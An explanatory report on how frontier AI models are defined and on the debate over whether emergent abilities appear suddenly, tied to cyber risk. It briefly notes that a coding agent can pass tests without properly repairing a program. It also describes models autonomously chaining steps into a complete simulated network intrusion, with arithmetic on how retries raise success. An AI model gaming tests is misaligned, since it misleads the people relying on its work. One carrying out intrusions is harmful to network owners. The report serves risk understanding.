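# Emergent capabilities of frontier AI models and why they raise cyber risk

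## What makes an AI model a "frontier" model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Most are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which take in text (and now usually images) and produce text or computer code. The British government adopted the term in 2023, and security agencies have since used it mainly in warnings. They worry that the newest models can do things older ones could not, above all plan over many steps, follow complex logic and write good code, and that these "emergent" abilities make attacks on computer systems faster, cheaper and easier.

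In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *The AI shift in cyber risk*. In it, six senior officials told business leaders that they expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement is three pages long and contains no measurements.

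Such warnings use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw. The software's maker fixes the flaw with a patch, an update that customers then have to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the maker does not yet know about it. Most vulnerabilities are minor. Finding and exploiting the serious ones has traditionally taken "rare expertise, deep system knowledge and significant time", according to an April statement by Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). As a result, many serious vulnerabilities have remained in widely used software for years.

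### From predicting text to doing things

Every language model begins with pretraining. The model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the formula, including a great deal of public program code. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software calculates a penalty from the probability p that the model gave the token that actually follows. The penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Researchers call the average penalty on unseen text the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

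Pretraining builds some version of the rules of grammar and of programming languages into a model's parameters, without anyone programming them in, because those rules help to predict the next token. According to the UK government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, pretraining took the "vast majority" of the computation and gave a model most of its core abilities. A freshly pretrained model is odd to use, though. It may well follow a question with three more, since lists of questions are common on the web.

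Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. Part of this stage is fine-tuning on a much smaller, curated set of good replies, usually together with people's ratings of which of two replies is better. OpenAI used roughly this method to make ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks came into wide use later. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the model makes several attempts at each. In a common version of the method, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average score is 0.25. The training software subtracts that average from each score to get a weight, then makes the two successes more probable, with a weight of +0.75, and the six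 failures less probable, with a weight of −0.25. The score depends only on the final answer, but attempts in which the model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and backs out of dead ends tend to pass more often, so training strengthens that pattern. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out its working, sometimes many thousands of tokens long, before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

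The method depends on results being easy to check, so progress is uneven across skills. Training "disproportionately favors" skills that are relatively easy to validate, such as coding, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Reasoning models also loosened the link between the computation used to train a model and the computation used to produce an answer. Producing one token takes very roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations, while an answer with 50,000 tokens of working takes about 10^16. The computation a model uses while working on a task is called inference compute, and in this example it rises a hundredfold without any change to the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,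 2026) found particularly large gains from more inference compute on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. It also concluded that improvement comes increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still help. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in May that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, results were still improving at the largest amount of inference compute it tried.

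A model on its own only produces text, however long it reasons. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and sometimes other agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

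The harness runs a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model outputs text that calls one of them, for instance to open a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. A model in such a loop is an agent because it acts and uses the results to choose its next action.

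Harnesses range from a few dozen lines of code to large systems such as Microsoft's MDASH, which directs more than 100 specialised agents to find flaws in software, debate them and prove that they are real. In an update on harnesses that describes MDASH, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that "it is the engineered system, not the model alone, that delivers capability". How far that is true has to be measured, but it already makes it harder to define the frontier by looking at models alone.

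### One repair job in 2022, 2024 and 2026

Suppose a small company's invoicing program drops the last line of any order that runs to a second page. The example below illustrates typical use in each period, but nobody ran it as a test.

With a chatbot of late 2022, the programmer does most of the debugging herself. She guesses which part of the code is at fault, pastes it into the chat and describes the symptom. Within seconds the chatbot returns an explanation and a rewritten version. If the mistake is of a common type and is in the lines she pasted, the rewrite may well be right. If it is in a page-layout file that she did not paste, the chatbot cannot see it and will often propose a plausible change to code that was fine. The chatbot also cannot run the program to test the change, so she copies the new version into the program, prints an invoice, sees that the line is still missing and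 goes back to the chat.

A good model of 2024 could take in far more text at once. Given a dozen files, it had a fair chance of connecting the layout file with the missing line. Harnesses that let a model edit files and run tests already existed, but agents were unreliable over more than a few steps. After making a mistake, an agent would often make further changes that relied on it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If the invoice fault takes a person an hour to trace, an unattended agent of 2024 would probably have failed.

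AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a seemingly more generous measurement of the same trend. The best models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023. The two sets of figures need not conflict, since completing a task "reliably" means succeeding much more often than 40% of the time.

By late 2026 the programmer can give an agent the customer's emailed complaint and access to a copy of the code, without telling it where to look. The agent searches the files, creates a long order to reproduce the fault and writes a test that fails while the line is missing. It corrects the page-break arithmetic and reruns all the tests. If the change has broken the credit notes, it tries again. The programmer then receives a patch with an explanation and the test results. She should still read the patch, because an agent can sometimes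 pass the tests without properly repairing the program. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide for security staff, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), defines agentic AI in similar terms, as systems that work towards an outcome "even when objectives are loosely defined", adapt to results and sometimes create subtasks or further agents.

As chatbots developed into agents, developers improved pretraining, added reinforcement learning on code, gave models more inference compute, and wrote better harnesses, all in the same period. Someone who sees only the finished repair cannot easily tell which of these changes made it possible, and any definition of "frontier" based on just one of them will misclassify some models.

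### Defining the frontier by capability

Security agencies mostly define frontier models by comparing them with other models. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, described them as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Australian guide for security staff repeats the end of that phrase almost word for word.

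Such a definition has the advantage of never going out of date, because it leaves out what the models can do. But that is what people worried about cyberattacks most want to know. A model that could find serious vulnerabilities in April can still find them in December, quite possibly at lower cost, even if better models have appeared and it may no longer count as frontier.

Which models count as frontier also depends on which abilities are compared. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture. Rankings get around this by averaging. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, for example, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The last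 two scores are for the "max" and "xhigh" settings, respectively, so they reflect both the model and a generous allowance of inference compute.

The top model was also unavailable at that moment, which matters because some agencies include availability in their definition. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), the Australian government's advice to its own departments, refers to "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". Read strictly, that wording would have excluded the highest-scoring model in the world. Excluding unavailable models makes some sense, because attackers can't use a model they can't access. But access can change overnight, and a developer may let selected organisations use a model long before the public can, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

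By November, OpenAI had taken second place on the index with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google had followed Gemini 4 Carbon with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher and cost about 17% less per task.

### Defining it by training compute

A legislator cannot easily work with a moving comparison, since a company has to know whether a duty applies to it. Two prominent laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the pretraining of a language model a rule of thumb is

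C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to make each forecast and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text thus needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is just under the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" rather than "frontier model". Under the text in force from July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this category if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high impact capabilities. The threshold is therefore a proxy for capability,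 and the Commission can change it as algorithms and hardware improve. A recital of the Act, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

California's SB 53 does use the word "frontier" and sets a compute threshold for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Pretraining a model with 400 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

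The law's definition of "catastrophic risks" includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

Counting operations is practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while test scores are available only afterwards and depend on how skilfully someone ran the test. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether developers can know in advance that they fall under it, how simple it is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. According to the National Law Review, the yearly review means that the law's scope "will likely evolve over time".

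California's compute threshold expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European threshold also counts more than pretraining. But the same number of operations can improve a model's abilities by very different amounts. A modest amount of reinforcement learning on code may improve a model's programming far more than equal compute spent on further pretraining, yet it adds little to the total. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In August guidance for company boards, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed illegal distillation among the ways advanced capabilities reach more people.

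Neither count includes inference compute. In the earlier example, the long answer took 10^16 operations, which is a hundred times as many as the short one but only about a billionth of the training compute. A user can get that improvement many times over without changing the model's legal status. A better harness doesn't add to either count.

The thresholds can also err in the opposite direction, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above that number even after newer models far surpass it. California's legislators noted a related gap in the opening findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

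### Defining it by date

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls frontier models "the most recent advanced AI models available". Recency alone is a poor guide. For example, on 20 November 2026 the company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It was among the newest models, but its score of 20 on the Intelligence Index was far below those of the leading models.

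Other sources use a date as a starting point. The Australian Signals Directorate told boards in August that frontier models "have been widely available since early 2023". *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of official warnings published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors in May 2026, gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as an example of "the most advanced AI systems currently available". A director who relied on that list would have put a three-year-old model in the same class as Claude Mythos, and might reasonably have questioned why officials were issuing warnings.

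### The abilities behind the warnings

The Australian guidance for boards also lists features that frontier models typically have: "advanced reasoning, software development capabilities, natural language processing or multimodal capabilities". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. The guidance then describes three threats: models can find vulnerabilities and quickly turn them into weapons, combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in, and carry out malicious activity with little or no human oversight.

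These claims are about the best recent systems, so they don't fit a category that goes back to early 2023 well. According to AISI's figures, the best models of late 2023 failed more than 95% of hour-long software tasks. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an undated post by the evaluation company Irregular, similarly says that eighteen months before it was written, frontier models "struggled with basic logic" and routinely failed at tasks that required foundational hacking skills. Irregular believes the improvement since then is genuine.

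Other descriptions are vaguer. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) wrote in May that training on massive datasets enables "superior reasoning and emerging capabilities". That explanation fits 2023 better than 2026, because it leaves out post-training and inference compute. By August, the AICD (2026) was describing frontier AI more specifically, in terms of reasoning, coding and the ability to solve problems autonomously.

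*Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an "anticipated step change in capability" over earlier generations in automation, reasoning and decision making. This is a forecast, and the Australian government's advice to its departments uses the same phrase. The two agencies did not reach the conclusion independently, because the New Zealand text draws on the Australian advisory and credits it.

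In April, the Australian Signals Directorate had described a gradual change rather than a step change. It wrote that each generation of models is better than the last at reading, reasoning about and manipulating code, so the cost and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities are "steadily decreasing". Researchers disagree about whether new abilities arrive in sudden jumps or only seem to, and the official warnings are divided too.

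## What does "emergent" mean, and are the sudden jumps real?

People who call an AI ability emergent may mean that nobody trained the model for it, that it appeared suddenly as models grew, or that something inside the model has reorganised. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that confusion about the term has often hampered discussion among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

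### Three meanings of one word

In its broadest sense, "emergent" describes any ability that nobody designed, such as the grammar a model picks up in pretraining. CSET points out that every ability of a language model is emergent in this sense, so the word doesn't distinguish some abilities from others. Some researchers therefore use it only for skills that developers did not explicitly train, such as solving analogies. This narrower definition is harder to apply now than it was in 2022, because developers deliberately train models on coding problems. Finding a flaw in a program is similar to repairing one, so a model's skill at finding flaws can be unplanned without being very surprising.

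The second meaning comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The rest of the paper makes clear that they meant abilities that appear suddenly, although the definition taken literally also covers abilities that grow slowly. Performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve for smaller models. Most of the technical literature uses the word this way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples, while noting that other researchers dispute that such abilities appear suddenly.

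Complexity science defines emergence more strictly, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) applied that definition to language models in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Their standard example is a fluid. A physicist could in principle describe flowing water by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few bulk quantities such as pressure are enough to predict the flow. Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's ability emergent only if the network had formed similarly compressed internal descriptions and used them to do the task.

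They list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold. First, adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description. Second, the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state has a new description. Third, the model uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently. Fourth, it forms a new internal "alphabet" for encoding patterns. Fifth, it can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

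A jump in a test score meets none of these conditions by itself. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a program that works only once the programmer adds the last control loop. The program's performance jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent. Emergence doesn't require a jump either, since the equations for fluids don't depend on any sudden change.

Evidence for the strict kind of emergence is thin. The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, but a later study described this as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compared larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In legal reasoning, the number of dimensions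 in the models' internal representations fell by 45% between the two sizes, while mathematical reasoning showed no such change. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, even a clear internal change need not coincide with a sudden change in behaviour.

Security agencies and developers mostly use the broad meaning, if they use the word at all. The AICD wrote of "emerging capabilities" without explaining the phrase. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the developments around Claude Mythos "not unexpected" and noted that OpenAI had warned in December 2025 of high cyber risk from forthcoming models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, stresses that Mythos and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models that turned out to be extraordinarily good at security tasks, but it does so under the heading "Frontier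 AI Capabilities Remain on Trend".

The Five Eyes statement comes closer to a claim about surprise. It says frontier models are expected to "exceed current industry expectations", according to CyberScoop, which noted that the statement cites no secret sources for its conclusions. But models could exceed those expectations simply because industry expects too little. The version published by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, also warns that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, but a smooth, steep trend would be enough to cause that without a sudden jump.

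### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered test results from five model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and plotted the scores against training compute. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few worked examples before a new question without training the model further.

One of their clearest cases was arithmetic with three-digit numbers. Small GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and the first clear rise came with the 13-billion-parameter model, trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite for three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Most of the improvement therefore happened between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap with no models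 in between to test.

The other case is a test called Word in Context. The model reads two sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing gets half the answers right. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so increasing scale was enough without changing the design.

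Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower these thresholds, and it did. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and took less compute to train.

The 2022 paper also reported a finding directly linked to today's reasoning models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is told to write out intermediate steps before answering, helped with mathematical word problems only from about 10^23 FLOP. Below that scale, models did better when they answered immediately. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Leonardo Berti and colleagues, counts 137 emergent abilities in Wei's full list.

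Wei and colleagues noted that many of their tests gave credit only for answers that matched exactly, which "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They checked six of the tasks and found that small models were already giving the correct answers a higher probability as they grew, even though their scores had not improved. They still considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks that only required choosing an answer.

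### How smooth progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a mathematical argument. They began with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they used a power law,

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability p of the correct token is e^(−L), which rises smoothly towards 1.

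Now suppose a task needs n tokens and the tester gives a point only if all of them are right. If the model has chance p of getting each token right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p^n. The table shows the case n = 10.

| Chance p that one token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
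| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors, most of the progress by that measure, but raises the all-or-nothing score to only 11%. Removing most of the last remaining error later adds 55 points. Someone who saw only the first and last models' scores in the right-hand column would conclude that the first model can't do the task and the last one can.

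The jumps look sharper because tests are often small and there are few large models. On a 100-question test, a model whose true score is 0.1% will get every question wrong about nine times out of ten, so it appears to have no ability at all. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single token and p^1 is just p. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. If it gives the right option 30% and a wrong one 31%, it scores 0, but shifting one percentage point from the wrong option to the right one raises the score to 1. If many questions are this close, a slight improvement changes many scores at once.

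In the first of three tests of the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. As the models got larger, exact accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^n predicts.

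Next they looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps came from the models, they should show up under most reasonable ways of scoring. But possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics, and in a hand-labelled list, two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some tasks under the multiple-choice score, but these disappeared when the team re-scored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

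In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden abilities in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

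This evidence shows that a harsh score can produce a jump, and probably did produce many of the famous ones, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and they concede that the errors on different tokens are not really independent. The House Science Committee was less careful. According to CSET, it wrote that the work had left the 2022 paper "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer himself also went further than his paper in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming".

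### Wei's defence

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied on his blog in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under a different metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. He argues that someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

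This is a good argument about usefulness, but relying on it largely means giving up the claim that something abrupt happens inside the model. Wei also defends that claim. He plotted the loss for a task in which the model converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, and the curve still had a large kink. On some other tasks, metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same scale as exact match did. The mirage argument assumes that loss on the task itself is smooth, so it can't explain a kink in that loss.

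Wei also responds to two criticisms of the graphs. Some critics attributed the jumps to the logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the size of the model. Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Others argued that the curve would look smooth with enough model sizes, since adding one parameter to a million can hardly take a model from 50% to 90%. Wei agrees, but replies that a continuous curve can still be flat for a long way before it rises, and that the rise can't be predicted from the flat part.

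Another weakness is that many abilities may not be simple functions of the probabilities of single tokens. The ReFORM Reading Group's slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Stanford, 2026) raise this doubt and add that sharp transitions are common in mathematics. In a network with random links, for example, groups whose members are all linked to each other go from very unlikely to almost certain over a narrow range of link density. A sharp threshold in a language model would therefore not be surprising.

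The scaling laws that make smoothness plausible describe the average loss over enormous amounts of text, which can differ from the loss on a particular task. If a model learned thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, the average could still fall smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis from Eric Michaud and colleagues and call it very interesting. The smooth average therefore doesn't settle whether individual skills appear suddenly, so researchers have to look at those skills directly.

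### Abilities that wait for a lower loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and, during training, repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. A small model trained on more text can therefore perform about as well as a large one trained on less.

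On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. (A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 11% for a typical correct token.) The team also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none scored clearly above chance on these four tests.

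To test whether harsh scoring was responsible for the jumps, Du and colleagues re-scored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the right option. That probability stayed flat until the models passed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected, but it can improve even when a model gets no better at identifying the right answer. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option chosen at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it instead gives each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, though it is still only guessing. The models in the experiment didn't get below 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

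This might partly explain why the earlier re-scoring of LaMDA looked smooth, although the models and tasks were different. At the least, it shows that a smooth metric can mislead too. Du and colleagues didn't re-score the word problems, so the p^n explanation could still apply to them.

Based on their results, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition fits the LLaMA case well, because a smaller model trained on more and better data can reach a lower loss. But loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 for one developer's model can't be compared directly with 2.2 for another's. The definition also leaves out training after pretraining, which can raise scores on tests such as MMLU. In their results, abilities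 began abruptly and then improved gradually. This supports the claim that extending the flat part of a curve fails as a forecast, but gives less support to the idea that a skill arrives all at once.

### Two identical models, two different outcomes

Nearly all the curves in this debate use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small model, changing only the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies at each size on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems.

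At many sizes, some copies could handle the longer sums, others mostly could not, and few fell in between. The smallest models all failed. At three layers, a minority of runs suddenly began to succeed, and the share of successes grew gradually from there. The typical result jumped only at the larger size where successes became more common than failures.

Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size, 45% at the second and 60% at the third. A laboratory that trains one model of each size is most likely to see failure at the first two sizes and success at the third, and may report a threshold there. Another laboratory using different seeds might put the threshold at the first size. The differences between models would be real, but neither laboratory would have found a fixed scale at which the ability appears.

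Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real language models. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained 80 copies on news text with MMLU questions mixed in. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split, with one group near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The split also appeared in the loss, a smooth measure, so harsh scoring can't be the whole explanation. The transition was real, but much of what the successful copies had learned was the rather modest skill of answering in multiple-choice format.

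*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual abilities during training. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with downloadable copies saved at many points in training, and examined ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned it at very different points in training, with larger models usually learning it earlier.

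This experiment is valuable because Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of a single correct token, so there was no cutoff and no long answer for p^n to apply to. The probability stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run.

They also found what had changed in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When the team took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the version of the model from just before it, that version gained most of the missing performance.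 The earlier model evidently had most of what it needed except these attention patterns.

In a simpler artificial task, nudging the attention towards the right pattern from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate. The abruptness can also depend on the model's design. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studied how models learn to copy, and found that loss dropped discontinuously with standard attention but declined continuously with a simplified form.

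So some sudden transitions are real by the standard Schaeffer and colleagues set. The best evidence comes from small models and simple skills, such as copying a token or following a format. A frontier model is thousands of times larger, and nobody can afford to train 80 copies of one to see how often a skill appears. Hacking or long-range planning may depend on a few such transitions, but these experiments don't test that.

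### When only complete success counts

For security, it may not matter much whether a jump is of this kind or comes from p^n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats emergence as relative to a particular series of models and a particular metric. For a network defender, one obvious metric is whether an attacker completes the intrusion. An intrusion that fails at the ninth of ten necessary steps has not achieved its aim, and CSET says more generally that a model that can almost perform a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

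Claude Mythos was a practical example in April 2026. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, AISI found that the model was not dramatically better than earlier ones at individual security tasks. But it was the first to link such tasks into a complete intrusion without human help, and on some runs it finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

The same arithmetic as before shows how a modest improvement can do this. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability 0.8, it completes all of them about once in 1,300 attempts. At 0.9 it succeeds about 3% of the time, at 0.95 about 19%, and at 0.98 about 52%. Going from 0.9 to 0.98 may well look like a small improvement on individual tasks, but here it makes success about 15 times as likely. These are not estimates for Mythos, because real steps are not equally hard and an agent that notices a mistake can often recover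 from it.

The success rate can rise even if the model doesn't change, because a harness can check the result of each step and have the model try again. If retrying fixes three-quarters of the failures, the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, and the rate for the whole chain rises from under 0.1% to 19%.

An attacker needs only one success, so in this simple model repeated attempts allow a weaker AI to become dangerous, but the jump is just as abrupt. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one complete success is about 0.1% when p is 0.7, 8% when it is 0.8 and 97% when it is 0.9. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the target. Someone searching a copy of a program on their own computer can fail unnoticed for as long as they can pay for the computing time, while failures inside a company's network may set off an alarm.

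The smooth score matters more when a skilled person works alongside the model. Over 32 steps, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the average number of steps that need human help from about six to about three. An expert attacker who can do those steps gains from every small improvement, long before the model can finish the job alone, but a novice who can't do them gains little until p is high enough for the model to complete the whole chain. AI may therefore help experts gradually and novices rather suddenly, even if the model's underlying skill grows steadily.

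## Can a new ability be predicted before a model has it?

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss fairly well before they train it, and its scores on familiar tests somewhat less well. They are much worse at forecasting when a model will first succeed at a particular task, which is the forecast that matters most for security. A software maker who knew in January that models would be able to find a certain kind of flaw by June could look for those flaws first.

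### Why loss is easier to forecast than success

To forecast loss, developers train a series of small models, plot loss against training compute and extend the curve. The usual formula is a power law,

L(C) = αC^(−β)

where C is compute, α and β are positive constants fitted to the small models, and L is the part of the loss that more training can remove. If β is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts L by about 11%. The curve is smooth partly because loss is an average over a great many tokens.

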